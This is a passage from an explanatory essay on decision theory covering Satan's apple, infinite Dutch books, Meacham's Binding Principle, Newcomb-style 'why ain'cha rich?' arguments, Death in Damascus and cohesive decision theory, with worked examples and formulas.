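| 2 | $4 if tails first comes up on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | $0.25 |
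| 3 | $10 if tails first comes up on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | $0.125 |

The second bet, for example, is worth 1/4 × $9 − 1/2 × $4 = $0.25. From then on, each bet's expected value is half that of the one before, so every bet is favourable. But if Bill accepts them all, he loses $1 for certain. If tails first comes up on toss 1, he wins $3 on the first bet and loses $4 on the second. If it first comes up on toss 2, he wins $9 and loses $10, and so on. If it never comes up, he loses $1 on the first bet.

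The reason becomes clear if he accepts only the first *N* bets. He then loses $1 if tails first comes up before toss *N*, and wins 3 × (2^*N* − 1) dollars if it first comes up on toss *N*. The expected value is $2 − $1/2^*N*, which approaches $2 as *N* grows. All of that value comes from the prize on the last bet, which gets larger and less likely with each added bet. If he accepts the whole list, there is no last bet, so there is no prize to win and he is left with only the $1 loss.

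If Bill has to decide about all the bets at once, his problem is like Eve's. Any finite number of bets is better than none, and there is no best number. Arntzenius and colleagues add that some infinite sets of bets have no expected value. The set of odd-numbered bets is one example, because the sum that should give its value does not converge. In their view, such a set has no definite place in the ranking.

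### Unbounded utility and Dutch books

The standard way to avoid losses like Bill's is to require that a rational person's utilities have an upper limit. Arntzenius and colleagues resist this requirement with the example of Methuselah. For any probability *p* above zero, there is some number *n* of extra years of life for which he prefers a chance *p* of getting them to a certain $1. If U(*n*) is the utility he assigns to *n* extra years, then *p* × U(*n*) > U($1), so U(*n*) > U($1)/*p*. The right-hand side grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so his utilities have no upper limit, yet his preferences seem perfectly coherent.

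They also show that Ivan could make his certain dollar from people whose utilities are bounded. He divides each bet into shares with a possible loss of $1 and sells every share to a different person. Every buyer has a favourable bet, and Ivan still collects $1 whatever the coin does. Eve also gets into trouble, although nothing in her story is worth more than 1 or less than −10. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in the discussion under his post *Trust in Bayes*. Someone with an upper limit of $1 would trade $0.50 today for $0.75 tomorrow, then that for $0.875 the day after, and could go on postponing the payment forever. Yudkowsky advises accepting some huge finite number of McGee's bets.

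A commenter there objects that this approach treats Dutch books as rational. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds individually favourable but that together guarantee her a loss. Philosophers often take vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality. Arntzenius and colleagues think the best argument for this relies on the principle that someone who finds each bet in a package favourable is committed to finding the whole package favourable. They reject the principle for infinite packages, because Eve finds it favourable to take each piece of the apple without being committed to taking the whole apple. They conclude that vulnerability to an infinite Dutch book is no evidence of irrationality, whether or not vulnerability to a finite one is.

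### Losses from only two choices

Some of their cases involve only two choices, so they can't be explained away by saying there is no best option. Two lottery tickets, A and B, are each worth some power of two in dollars. If one is worth $1, the other is worth $2. Otherwise, whatever one is worth, the other is worth twice as much with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7. An official tells the player that A is worth $4. For a cent, he will add B's value minus A's to her account. B's expected value is now 3/7 × $8 + 4/7 × $2, or about $4.57, so she pays.

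The official then erases her memory of A's value, tells her that B is worth, say, $8, and offers to reverse the exchange for another cent. A's expected value is now about $9.14, so she pays again. The two exchanges cancel out, and she has lost two cents. She may have planned to pay only once, but in the second round she expects to gain over a dollar by breaking the plan. Arntzenius and colleagues ask, "how can the reasoning at either round be faulted?"

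In another of their cases, the agent forgets nothing, so erased memory can't be to blame. The case depends on a strange feature that credences can have when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose someone thinks that every positive whole number is equally likely to win a lottery, and her credence that the winner is odd is 1/2. She will soon learn which of these groups contains the winner: {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on. Each group has one odd number and two even ones, so whichever group it is, her credence that the winner is odd will fall to 1/3. Credences like these are called non-conglomerable.

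Gretel has such credences about a dart that has just hit a board. Her credence that it landed in a certain region is 1/3, but whatever she is about to learn about where it landed will raise this to 2/3. Before she learns it, she accepts a bet that costs her $3 if the dart is in the region and pays her $2 otherwise. Afterwards she accepts a bet that pays her $2 if the dart is in the region and costs her $3 otherwise. Each bet has an expected value of about $0.33 when she accepts it, but together they lose her $1 wherever the dart is. She can foresee all of this, and she would commit to refusing the second bet if she could bind herself. Since she can't, Arntzenius and colleagues regard her as rational but exploitable.

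Gretel keeps the same values, updates by conditionalization, and faces no predictor, but the choice that later looks best to her conflicts with the plan that looked best at the start. One could avoid the conflict by holding that rational credences are always conglomerable. Arntzenius and colleagues think this is too restrictive, because decision theory would then have little application to people who are uncertain over a continuous range of outcomes, such as the points on a dartboard.

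### Later replies

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, trace Eve's trouble to what they call discontinuity at infinity. The utilities of taking no pieces, one, two and three are 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, and they approach 1 as she takes more. But the sets of pieces approach the whole apple, which has a utility of −9.

This makes Eve resemble someone with intransitive preferences, who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Such a person will pay a little for each exchange and end up with what she had at first. Many philosophers take this "money pump" to show that her preferences are irrational. Eve's preferences are transitive, but a similar scheme works against her. If she starts with the whole apple, she will pay to have nothing instead, then pay to have the first piece, then the first two, and after infinitely many exchanges she will have the whole apple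 again.

Bartha and colleagues consider whether Eve could escape through deliberation, by revising her credences about what she will do in light of what currently looks best until they settle. In their model, the credences settle only when she is certain, for each piece, whether she would take it after taking all the earlier ones. In some of these states she is certain that she will refuse a particular later piece, so she can safely take the earlier ones and stay in the Garden. But she remains certain of the refusal only because the revision rule never changes a credence of 0 or 1. They conclude that if neither binding nor deliberation solves the problem, money pump arguments are invalid. Eve's loss would then not be evidence against her decision rule, whether or not she could have bound herself.

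Bales also defends causal decision theory without relying on binding. Every sequence of choices open to Eve is worse than some other, so a critic who faults the theory for leading her to a worse sequence than she could have made would have to call her irrational whatever she did. Taking everything does leave her worse off than when she started, but Bales sees no reason to give her starting point special weight.

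So the critic can't demand the best sequence, but she may not need to. A standard such as Meacham's, which requires only that the agent come close to the limit, would permit Eve to take twenty pieces but not every piece.

The cases with only two choices need a different treatment, as Russell and Isaacs (2020) show with an example in *Infinite Prospects*. Lin values each dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg gamble, which pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. If the game stopped after *n* tosses, the ticket would have an expected value of $*n*, so the full gamble is worth more to her than any finite sum, even though it is certain to pay a finite sum.

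A stranger across town offers to swap Lin's ticket to a St. Petersburg gamble for a ticket to a separate one and add $100. The trip costs only $50, so Lin goes. At the door she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own is still worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever amount the stranger's ticket had paid.

Lin has only three strategies. Staying at home is certain to leave her $50 better off than going and keeping her ticket, and no other strategy dominates staying at home. Eve is excused when she chooses a whole set because every option is worse than some other, but this can't excuse Lin. Arntzenius and colleagues can still say that each of Lin's choices was faultless when she made it. Russell and Isaacs reply that this defence has nothing to do with infinity. It would equally excuse the naive agent in McClennen's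 tree, who in effect wastes a dollar.

The Sure Thing Principle, a central part of standard decision theory, is at stake here. It requires that if someone would prefer one option to another whatever she learned about some question, she prefer it before she learns the answer. The usual version covers questions with finitely many possible answers, and one of the main arguments for it is that people who violate it end up with dominated strategies. Russell and Isaacs argue that this argument supports equally well an extended version for questions with countably infinitely many possible answers. Lin violates the extended version because she would prefer her own ticket whatever she learned the stranger's paid, and would prefer the stranger's whatever she learned her own paid.

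Russell and Isaacs don't think a different way of following plans would solve her problem. They regard resolute choice as giving up, because decision theory would then guide only one special decision. A sophisticated chooser would avoid the wasted trip, but she does badly in a variant where the stranger is coming to her. He will tell her what her ticket has paid, then offer to trade his ticket for hers and $100. She foresees that she will accept, which looks like a bad deal now. So she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, when she could have met him and kept her ticket for nothing.

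If the extended principle is right, Lin's preferences are at fault. The principle rules out any endless series of prospects each at least twice as good as the last, relative to some fixed baseline. It doesn't rule out infinite value, since someone may care about one thing infinitely more than another. The problem also affects theories that add new kinds of utility. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, use the surreal numbers, a number system that includes infinite quantities of many sizes, to build a decision theory that respects dominance even when values are infinite. But Russell and Isaacs argue that no utility of any kind could fit the St. Petersburg gamble as Lin values it. The gamble's utility would have to be greater than the utility of every finite sum, but smaller than the utility of anything better than every finite sum.

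Russell and Isaacs's principle also rules out Methuselah's preferences. Anyone with those preferences would give up any finite lifespan for a gamble that is certain to yield a finite one, and can end up paying to avoid information, as Lin does. Russell and Isaacs admit that the preferences seem fine to them, and they don't know whether to reject them or the principle.

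## 2010: Meacham's case against blaming the lack of binding

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne excused Eve's decision rule because she would have stayed in the Garden if she could have bound herself. Meacham generalized this excuse into the Binding Principle, according to which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He then asked what else the principle would excuse, and whether anyone should accept it.

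The 2004 paper suggests the principle without stating it. In a May 2009 draft, Meacham wrote that one of the paper's authors had confirmed this reading, but only on his own behalf. In the published article, Meacham wrote that the authors had confirmed it.

Elga pointed out to Meacham that the principle needs a restriction. A rule could require people to maximize expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimize it if they can't. Only people who can't bind themselves would be badly advised, but nobody would excuse the rule for that reason. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules of the standard form, whose prescriptions depend only on the agent's current credences, utilities and available acts.

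### Extra options or extra willpower

An agent might be able to bind herself because she has extra options, or because she has extra willpower. Meacham makes the idea of extra options precise by adding to every choice point in the agent's decision tree one "binding act" for each comprehensive strategy. A binding act leads straight to the outcome that someone at that point would have reached by following the strategy. The enlarged tree is the *binding closure* of the original, and an agent can bind herself, in this sense, if she is in such a tree. In Eve's case, the binding acts are commitments to take a particular selection of the pieces. Meacham also allows for partial commitments, which settle only some of an agent's later choices.

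An agent with extra willpower has only the original options, but she always carries out what she plans. Meacham argues that this would not help anyone who follows standard decision theory. If Eve plans to do what the theory recommends for each piece, she takes them all, just as she would have done without extra willpower. If she plans to stop after a million pieces and does so, she is no longer following the theory, because it recommends taking the next piece. The 2004 paper claims that people who follow standard decision theory do better if they can bind themselves, and this is true only if binding means having extra options. Meacham accepts that one could describe an agent with extra willpower as having an extra option, since resolving on a plan takes her directly to its outcome, but she then counts as having binding acts.

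This definition creates a problem for restricting the principle to rules of the standard form. There are infinitely many comprehensive strategies, so an agent who can bind herself always has infinitely many acts. Suppose a rule requires her to maximize expected utility when she has infinitely many acts and to minimize it when she has finitely many. The rule has the standard form and gives bad advice only to agents who can't bind themselves, so it is still excused under the restricted principle. A defender could exclude such rules one by one, but would then need some other account of which rules should be excused.

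### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidential and causal decision theorists both expect one-boxers to leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Evidential decision theorists often take this as a reason to prefer their theory, an argument known as "why ain'cha rich?" Causal decision theorists usually reply, following Gibbard and Harper, that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. Meacham finds this reply unsatisfying, because it shows only that causal decision theory is consistent. An evidential decision theorist will say that if people can count on a reward for an act, the act is rational.

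A more ambitious reply is to give cases in which followers of EDT predictably end up poor, such as Gibbard and Harper's transparent boxes. Once the agent has looked inside, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents. An agent who follows either EDT or CDT therefore takes both boxes and usually misses the million. If wealth were a sign of rationality, it would be rational to leave $1,000 in plain view, but that is irrational according to both theories.

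In *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory* (2008), Arntzenius added a case in which CDT does better than EDT. The Yankees play the Red Sox repeatedly and have a 90% chance of winning each game. Before each game, the agent must choose one of two bets.

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

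Just before she chooses, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win or lose her bet. If she follows EDT and hears that she will win, she prefers winning $2 on the Red Sox to winning $1 on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she prefers losing $1 on the Red Sox to losing $2 on the Yankees. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time. Over ten games she can expect to win once and lose nine times, for a net loss of $7. A causal decision theorist reasons that her bet has no influence on the game, so she ignores the announcement and bets on the Yankees every time. She can expect a net gain of $7.

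Meacham has to exclude some bettors, as he does with the transparent boxes. One example is someone who would bet on the Red Sox if told she will win, and on the Yankees if told she will lose. If the Yankees are going to win, either prediction would be false once the predictor told her.

An evidential decision theorist who can bind herself avoids both losses. With the transparent boxes, she commits to the left-hand one before she looks, and so finds the million. With the baseball bets, she commits to betting on the Yankees before she hears the first announcement, because at that point this bet is worth $0.70 to her and the other is worth −$0.70. Only evidential decision theorists who can't bind themselves end up poor, so according to the Binding Principle neither case counts against evidential decision theory.

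Causal decision theorists can't use the same excuse in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born. Nothing she does, including binding herself, can influence the prediction. Committing to one box therefore looks $1,000 worse to her than committing to both, so she takes both and almost certainly finds the opaque box empty. Under the Binding Principle, then, the argument from wealth counts against CDT and not against EDT. This is awkward for the three philosophers who proposed the excuse, all of them causal decision theorists, and especially for Arntzenius, who devised the baseball case to answer the argument from wealth.

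Meacham denies that a critic could raise a parallel objection to EDT by supposing that the agent's initial credences already reflect what the boxes hold. Such an agent would never have been ignorant of the contents, so she would have no reason to bind herself to one box and would end up with $1,000. But the argument from wealth has force when someone expects a course of action to make her richer and rejects it anyway. This agent has believed from the beginning that the million isn't there, so she has never expected to gain by taking one box.

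Evidential decision theorists have also answered Arntzenius without mentioning binding. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the baseball case is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages the bettors' returns over the wrong population of acts. Ahmed later argued that what is foreseeable depends on what the agent knows when she chooses. For example, among people who have just heard that they will win their bets, those who bet on the Red Sox get $2 and those who bet on the Yankees get $1.

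Wolfgang Schwarz replies in *Why ain'cha rich?* that Ahmed's comparison assumes EDT, because it groups people by the information they have. A causal decision theorist would group them by the facts they can't control. In Newcomb's problem this means comparing people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, and among them two-boxers always get $1,000 more. Schwarz sees no neutral way to decide which people face the same choice, and concludes that arguments from wealth always beg the question. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow proposes a causalist alternative that judges rationality by how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. If either is right, causal decision theorists can answer the argument from wealth whatever one thinks of binding.

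### Rules that recommend themselves

Following a suggestion by Brian Skyrms, Meacham next tests whether a decision rule would recommend itself, which doesn't require comparing different people. A *perspective* consists of credences and utilities. From any perspective, a rule such as EDT ranks comprehensive strategies by their expected utility. The rule is *self-recommending* from that perspective if the strategies describing how its followers behave are among those it ranks best.

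Requiring a rule to recommend itself from every perspective would be too demanding. An agent who expects to lose her memory, her present values or her self-control could prefer a strategy that departs from her rule without doubting the rule. Meacham therefore considers only agents who believe that they will update by conditionalization, that their utilities will stay the same, and that they have a negligible chance of deviating from the rule.

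Both standard theories, EDT and CDT, still do badly by their own standards, which makes their failures harder to dismiss than the argument from wealth. Before the prediction about the transparent boxes is made, EDT ranks the strategy of taking only the left-hand box above the strategy its followers will carry out. CDT ranks taking only the first hundred pieces of Satan's apple above taking every piece, but its followers take every piece.

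Both failures disappear if the agents can bind themselves. The evidential decision theorist commits herself to the left-hand box, and the causal decision theorist commits herself to some large finite number of pieces, so each theory ranks what its followers do as highly as any alternative. Anyone who accepts the Binding Principle can therefore say that both theories recommend themselves wherever they should.

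### Death in Damascus

A decision is unstable if, whichever act the agent supposes she will perform, some other act then looks better. Gibbard and Harper's example is a man who has an appointment with Death tomorrow, in either Aleppo or Damascus. Death wrote the name of the city in his appointment book weeks ago, after making a highly reliable prediction of where the man would be. The man will die if he goes to that city and survive if he goes to the other.

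Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, works out what CDT implies if Death's predictions are perfect. Let surviving be worth 1 and dying 0. The man's credence that Death is in Damascus equals his credence that he himself will go there, so the expected utility of going to Aleppo is

U(Aleppo) = cr(Damascus)

and likewise U(Damascus) = cr(Aleppo). As soon as he thinks it likely that he will go to one city, the other looks better. EDT doesn't produce this instability. It evaluates each journey on the supposition that he makes it, and it assigns no value to going to Damascus given that he goes to Aleppo.

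Gibbard and Harper think that the strangeness lies in the man's predicament and not in CDT. The man will end up in one city or the other anyway, so the instability leads to no odd behaviour. Gallow thinks the instability is a real defect, because an act shouldn't stop being permissible just because someone is about to perform it. But he thinks CDT is right that if the man goes to Aleppo and finds Death there, going to Damascus would have saved him.

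Gallow's main subject is foreknowledge, meaning knowledge that comes from the future events it is about, such as a true report from a time traveller. He argues that it creates no new problems for CDT. The baseball bets support his argument because they contain the same instability as Death in Damascus. Arntzenius assumed that the causal decision theorist has no credences about which bet she will make. Suppose instead that she does, and that the predictor has told her she will lose. Let *p* be her credence that she will bet on the Yankees. Since she is sure to lose, *p* is also her credence that the Yankees will lose. Betting on them has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × $1 − *p* × $2 = $1 − $3*p*, and betting on the Red Sox has an expected value of $3*p* − $1. The Yankees are the better bet only while *p* is below 1/3, and betting on them looks worse as she becomes more confident that she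 will do it. She makes her steady profit of $7 only if she either doesn't think about her own choice or binds herself beforehand.

Reed Richter described a version of Death in Damascus in which instability leaves the man worse off. He is in the desert, halfway between the two cities, and decides on his route one step at a time. Either city is an hour away, and night falls in five hours. If he is still outside at nightfall, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city. He is also tired, hungry and thirsty. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns back. The same happens as he approaches Damascus. He wanders for four hours, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. He could have predicted this and spent the four hours in a tavern instead.

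Meacham adds that after every step the man may involuntarily take further steps in random directions, so being closer to Aleppo makes it more likely that he will end up there. Without this addition, one might doubt that a few steps towards Aleppo should change his credences if he expects to turn round.

If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and commit to walking there, so under the Binding Principle CDT isn't to blame for the wasted hours. But binding doesn't remove the instability. Committing to Aleppo is as much evidence that Death is in Aleppo as walking there would be, so he will wish he had chosen Damascus, and the commitment will only stop him from acting on that wish.

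### A different decision problem

Some causal decision theorists had already offered a similar excuse for instability, based on *mixed acts*. A mixed act is a probability distribution over ordinary, or "pure", acts, as when the man tosses a coin to decide between the cities. If Death can't predict the coin, the man has a 50% chance of surviving, and the instability tends to disappear. One might conclude that instability doesn't count against CDT, since it arises only for agents without access to mixed acts. Meacham calls this the Mixed Acts Principle and thinks it is implausible.

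In the original story the man has two options and is almost certain to die. With mixed acts he has infinitely many options, one for each probability of going to Aleppo. He also has a suitable chance device, the willpower to obey it, and an opponent who can't foresee its results. This is a different decision problem, and good advice in it doesn't make up for bad advice in the original. Mixed acts would be useful to have, but so would omniscience, and nobody thinks we can ignore a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

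Meacham makes the same objection to the Binding Principle. The ability to bind herself adds acts to the agent's decision problem, which makes it a different problem. When critics complain that standard decision theory leads Eve to disaster, "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" (2004) replies that she would be fine if she could bind herself. That is true, but it shows only that she would be fine in a different situation.

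Arntzenius would have difficulty resisting this objection, because he made much the same complaint about mixed acts in 2008. He wrote that giving the agent a chance device would amount to "a different decision situation". He tentatively treats a mixed decision instead as the credences a rational agent has about her own acts when she finishes deliberating. He would need to explain why adding a chance device changes the problem in a way that adding binding acts doesn't.

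Meacham suggests that the Binding Principle seems plausible because people confuse it with a version of "ought implies can". On this weaker claim, a decision rule can't be faulted for a bad result that *no* rule could avoid without binding. Meacham accepts the claim, but it doesn't help standard decision theory, because some rules do avoid the bad results for agents who can't bind themselves. He cites his own cohesive decision theory and the proposals of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen. Likewise, the corresponding claim about mixed acts doesn't excuse CDT's instability, because EDT avoids instability without mixed acts.

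His conclusion is modest. Standard decision theory could still be the best theory overall, but its defenders have to count these results against it.

### Can the excuse be repaired?

Eve would avoid the disaster if she kept her decision rule but had the power to bind herself. She would also avoid it if her powers stayed the same and we changed her rule instead. So even if the 2004 paper's comparison with binding was meant as a diagnosis, as a defender could say, it gives no reason to blame the missing power rather than the rule.

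The defender might instead deny that an unbound Eve *can* stop. Nothing physically prevents her from refusing a piece, so the defender must mean that she can't rationally refuse one. But Meacham disagrees with the 2004 paper on exactly this point, so the defender can't take it for granted.

A better defence would drop the Binding Principle and rely on the 2004 paper's analogy with separate advisors and its case against global norms. But Meacham's rule isn't a global norm, since it prescribes particular acts in particular decisions, as standard decision theory does. The defender is left with the claim that Eve should take each piece because taking it dominates refusing it. Adding that Eve would have done better with the power to bind herself is unnecessary for readers who accept this claim and unlikely to persuade those who don't.

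Causal decision theorists have another reason to give up the principle, because it would also excuse EDT in later cases that they regard as clear counterexamples. In one of Gallow's cases, Santa has left a toy for one of two sisters and coal for the other. An oracle who can see the future tells one sister that the gift she puts a decorative sticker on will be the one containing the toy. If she follows EDT and values the toy at $100, she will pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift, although this can't change what is inside. Before the oracle spoke, she would have seen nothing to gain from the sticker and would have committed herself not to pay.

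In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a prisoner, John, whose captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. He sees a light in each of two rounds, and his memory is erased in between. The light has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. He is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red.

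John now sees red and doesn't know which round it is. If he doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he does pay, this may be the second round, with a red light that he himself arranged after an earlier red one, or one that followed an earlier green one. In the second of these possibilities the lights leave the chance of torture at 50%, so his overall credence is below 0.9. EDT therefore tells him to pay, though his dollar does nothing except make the red light less informative. (Isaacs and Levinstein note that this calculation depends on rejecting one disputed view about evidence of this kind.)

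They think this is worse than paying to avoid seeing what is in Newcomb's box, because John has no later decision to protect. But if he could have bound himself before the first light, he would have bound himself not to pay, since a policy of paying is no evidence about the coin. According to the Binding Principle, then, his payment does not count against EDT.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, gives a case with larger stakes. A player sees how a fair coin landed and announces "up" or "down". A demon who has predicted her strategy hears the announcement and then guesses how the coin landed.

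- **Heads:** "up" pays her 400 if the demon guesses wrong and 40 if it guesses right. "Down" pays nothing.
- **Tails:** "up" pays 28 or 40, depending on the guess. "Down" pays 44 if the demon guesses right and nothing otherwise.

Every theory recommends saying "up" on heads. On tails, EDT recommends saying "down", because she can then expect that the demon foresaw this and will guess right. Her announcements always reveal how the coin landed, so she averages (40 + 44)/2 = 42. Under the version of causal decision theory that Gallow defends, she says "up" either way. The demon learns nothing and guesses at random, so she averages (400 + 40 + 28 + 40)/4 = 127. An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself before the toss would also commit to saying "up" either way, and the Binding Principle would again excuse her theory.

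Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is false. EDT would have the higher average if the prize were below 60 instead of 400, although the prize plays no part in the choice on tails, the only choice where the two theories differ. He takes this to show that comparing average returns tests which theory it would have been best to adopt originally, and neither theory tells an agent to choose on that basis. He leaves open whether a theory that does could fairly appeal to such comparisons.

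## 2010: cohesive decision theory, its formula and its application

To reject the Binding Principle, Meacham needed a decision rule that allows Eve to stay in the Garden without giving her any new powers, and cohesive decision theory is such a rule. Roughly, it requires an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to at the very start. It takes about a page of the 2010 article, and most of the discussion of its merits is in one long footnote.

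### The formula

Meacham scores each comprehensive strategy by its *cohesive expected utility*:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

Here CS is the proposition that the agent follows a particular strategy, and the sum runs over every possibility w. Her initial utility for w is iu(w), and ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows the strategy. "Initial" means, roughly, before she had any evidence. As in ordinary expected utility, the colon can stand for different kinds of supposition. Conditional credence gives an evidential version of the theory, and imaging gives a causal version.

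The agent should perform the act that a highest-scoring strategy prescribes. To apply the rule, she would list the strategies, score each by her initial credences and utilities, and look up what the best one prescribes for her current problem. Nobody could write out the full list, since a strategy covers every problem she could ever face. In practice one compares strategies that differ only in the situations at issue, which is safe as long as the rest of her behaviour doesn't affect them. She doesn't have to go through these steps herself, because Meacham treats decision theory as an account of which acts people ought to perform, not of how they ought to reason.

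An agent who follows this rule still uses what she has learned. Her current credences do not affect the strategies' scores, but they are part of the best strategy's input, which is a decision problem made up of her current credences, her current utilities and her available acts. For the trader with the market stall, the best strategy is to load ice cream if it is dry and umbrellas if it is wet. When she wakes to rain, the strategy's score is still $60, but she loads umbrellas because the wet-weather part of the strategy now applies.

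### The transparent boxes

In Gibbard and Harper's case, each relevant strategy specifies what the agent does when she sees the million and when she sees an empty left-hand box. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about people who would do the same in both situations.

| If the left-hand box is full | If it is empty | Which predictions would be correct | Value by initial credences |
|---|---|---|---|
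| Take it alone | Take it alone | "One box" | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | "Two boxes" | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 |
| Take it alone | Take both | Either | $1,000 with a stingy predictor |
| Take both | Take it alone | Neither | None, as the rules exclude her |

The best strategy is to take the left-hand box alone, whatever is in it. An agent who follows this strategy usually sees the million, takes it, and leaves the $1,000 behind. One time in a hundred she sees an empty box, takes it, and gets nothing.

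Meacham's assumption that the predictor is stingy matters because the predictor's accuracy doesn't determine whether it fills the left-hand box for someone who would take that box alone if it is full and both if it is empty. If the predictor fills her box with probability q, her strategy is worth $1,000 + $999,000q, which exceeds $990,000 once q is above about 0.99. With a predictor that generous, the cohesive agent would still take only the left-hand box if it were full, but she would take both if it were empty.

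These figures are for the evidential version. The causal version agrees only if following a strategy would influence the prediction. If nothing she does can influence it, imaging leaves her credence about the contents unchanged, and taking both boxes scores $1,000 more.

Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the cohesive agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because this conforms to a hypothetical prior plan, not because it is good news. Greene describes the disagreement over one-boxing in terms of experiments. If an experimenter varies people's acts and controls for the prediction, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. If she instead varies the decision theory they follow and lets the predictor respond, those whose theory recommends one box tend to get the $1 million.

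### When the two rules agree

The trader's cohesive act is also the act that looks best to her that morning. The two rules agree in a large class of problems, and the proof helps explain why they disagree in others.

Suppose an agent faces a finite decision tree, conditionalizes on what she learns, keeps the same utilities and is sure to carry out her plan. Suppose also that the chance of reaching a situation depends only on the acts that lead up to it, and that the consequences of an act there depend only on that act and any later ones. Then what her plan says about other situations makes no difference.

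Start with a tree in which she learns something and then makes a single choice. Let P(s) be her initial credence that she will find herself in situation s. Let V(s, a) be the expected utility of act a there, by her initial utilities and her initial credences conditional on s. If CS(s) is the act that the strategy prescribes in s, then

CoEU(CS) = Σ P(s) · V(s, CS(s))

Suppose the best strategy prescribes act a in some situation s that has a chance of arising, although another act b has a higher value there. If we change the strategy to prescribe b in s and leave the rest alone, P(s) and all the other terms stay the same by assumption. The score therefore rises by P(s) × [V(s, b) − V(s, a)], which is more than zero, so the original strategy wasn't the best. The best strategy must prescribe an act with the highest value in every situation that might arise. Because the agent conditionalizes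 and her utilities stay the same, V(s, a) is also the expected utility she assigns to a once she is in s. The cohesive act is therefore one that standard decision theory recommends.

In a tree with several rounds of choices, the argument applies first to the last round. The best act at each of those final choice points has a fixed value, whatever the agent's plan says elsewhere, so one can replace the choice with a prize of that value. A standard agent who foresees her later choices values them the same way. This replacement shortens the tree by one round, and the argument repeats until it reaches the first choice.

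The result covers only situations that the best plan might lead to. If the stall cost $90 to rent, the trader's best plan would be to stay at home, and the plan's score wouldn't depend on its loading instructions. If she rented the stall by mistake, standard decision theory would still recommend ice cream on a dry morning, but Meacham's rule as stated would also permit umbrellas. Siniscalchi's *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (2010) includes a similar proviso. With Bayesian updating and stable preferences, the plan that is best at the start is still best at any later point that the agent had a positive chance of reaching.

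One of Siniscalchi's examples shows how much the proof relies on the score being a sum of separate terms. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone will win a prize if the ball drawn is green. If it isn't, she will be told so and can then bet on amber or blue for the same prize. She judges each plan by the worst composition the urn might have. At the outset, she prefers the plan to bet on blue, because it guarantees her 60 winning balls, while the plan to bet on amber might give her only 30. But once she learns that the ball isn't green, she prefers to bet on amber, because there might be no blue balls.

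Lim and Park (2026) argue in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that statistical rules chosen for their worst-case performance can fail in a similar way. A researcher may want to depart from such a rule once she sees the data. If she instead maximizes expected utility under her prior and updates by Bayes' rule, the action her rule prescribes is still best after the data arrive.

In *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, Huttegger and Rothfus (2021) prove a version of the agreement result for evidential decision theory. They treat a plan as a set of conditionals, such as "if it rains, I'll load umbrellas", and assume that the set's value is the sum of its members' values.

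Agreement can fail if we instead treat a plan as the bare claim that one of its possible outcomes will occur. The plan to take only the left-hand transparent box then amounts to "an empty box and $0, or a full box and $1,000,000", and the plan to take both amounts to "an empty box and $1,000, or a full box and $1,001,000". Taking both is $1,000 better in either case, but the plan to take one is much better news because it makes a full box likely. An evidential decision theorist could avoid the conflict by adopting Huttegger and Rothfus's assumption and valuing each conditional separately. She would then favour taking both boxes from the start and never want to abandon her plan, but she would still usually find the left-hand box empty.

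The causal version also needs the assumption that the agent's acts are not evidence about anything they don't influence. Without it, imaging on a whole plan at the start can give a different result from conditionalizing on its first step and then imaging on the second. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz proves that under certain conditions a causal decision theorist who may choose a plan may also choose each act in it when the time comes. One condition is that she is never unsure what she would go on to choose.

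In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow describes a case in which an agent's plan and her acts conflict. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C. She can then keep it or pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has predicted which box she will end up with, and has put nothing in that box, $100 in the next one and a bill for $100 in the third.

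Picking a box and keeping it is $60 better than getting the same box by an exchange, so the best plan involves no exchange. But once she has picked A, she is confident that the predictor foresaw A or B, and therefore that A doesn't hold $100. If x is her credence that she will keep A, keeping it has an expected value of $100x − $100, and exchanging it has an expected value of $100x − $60. She therefore pays $60 and ends up with an empty box. Under the causal version of Meacham's rule, she would keep her first box.

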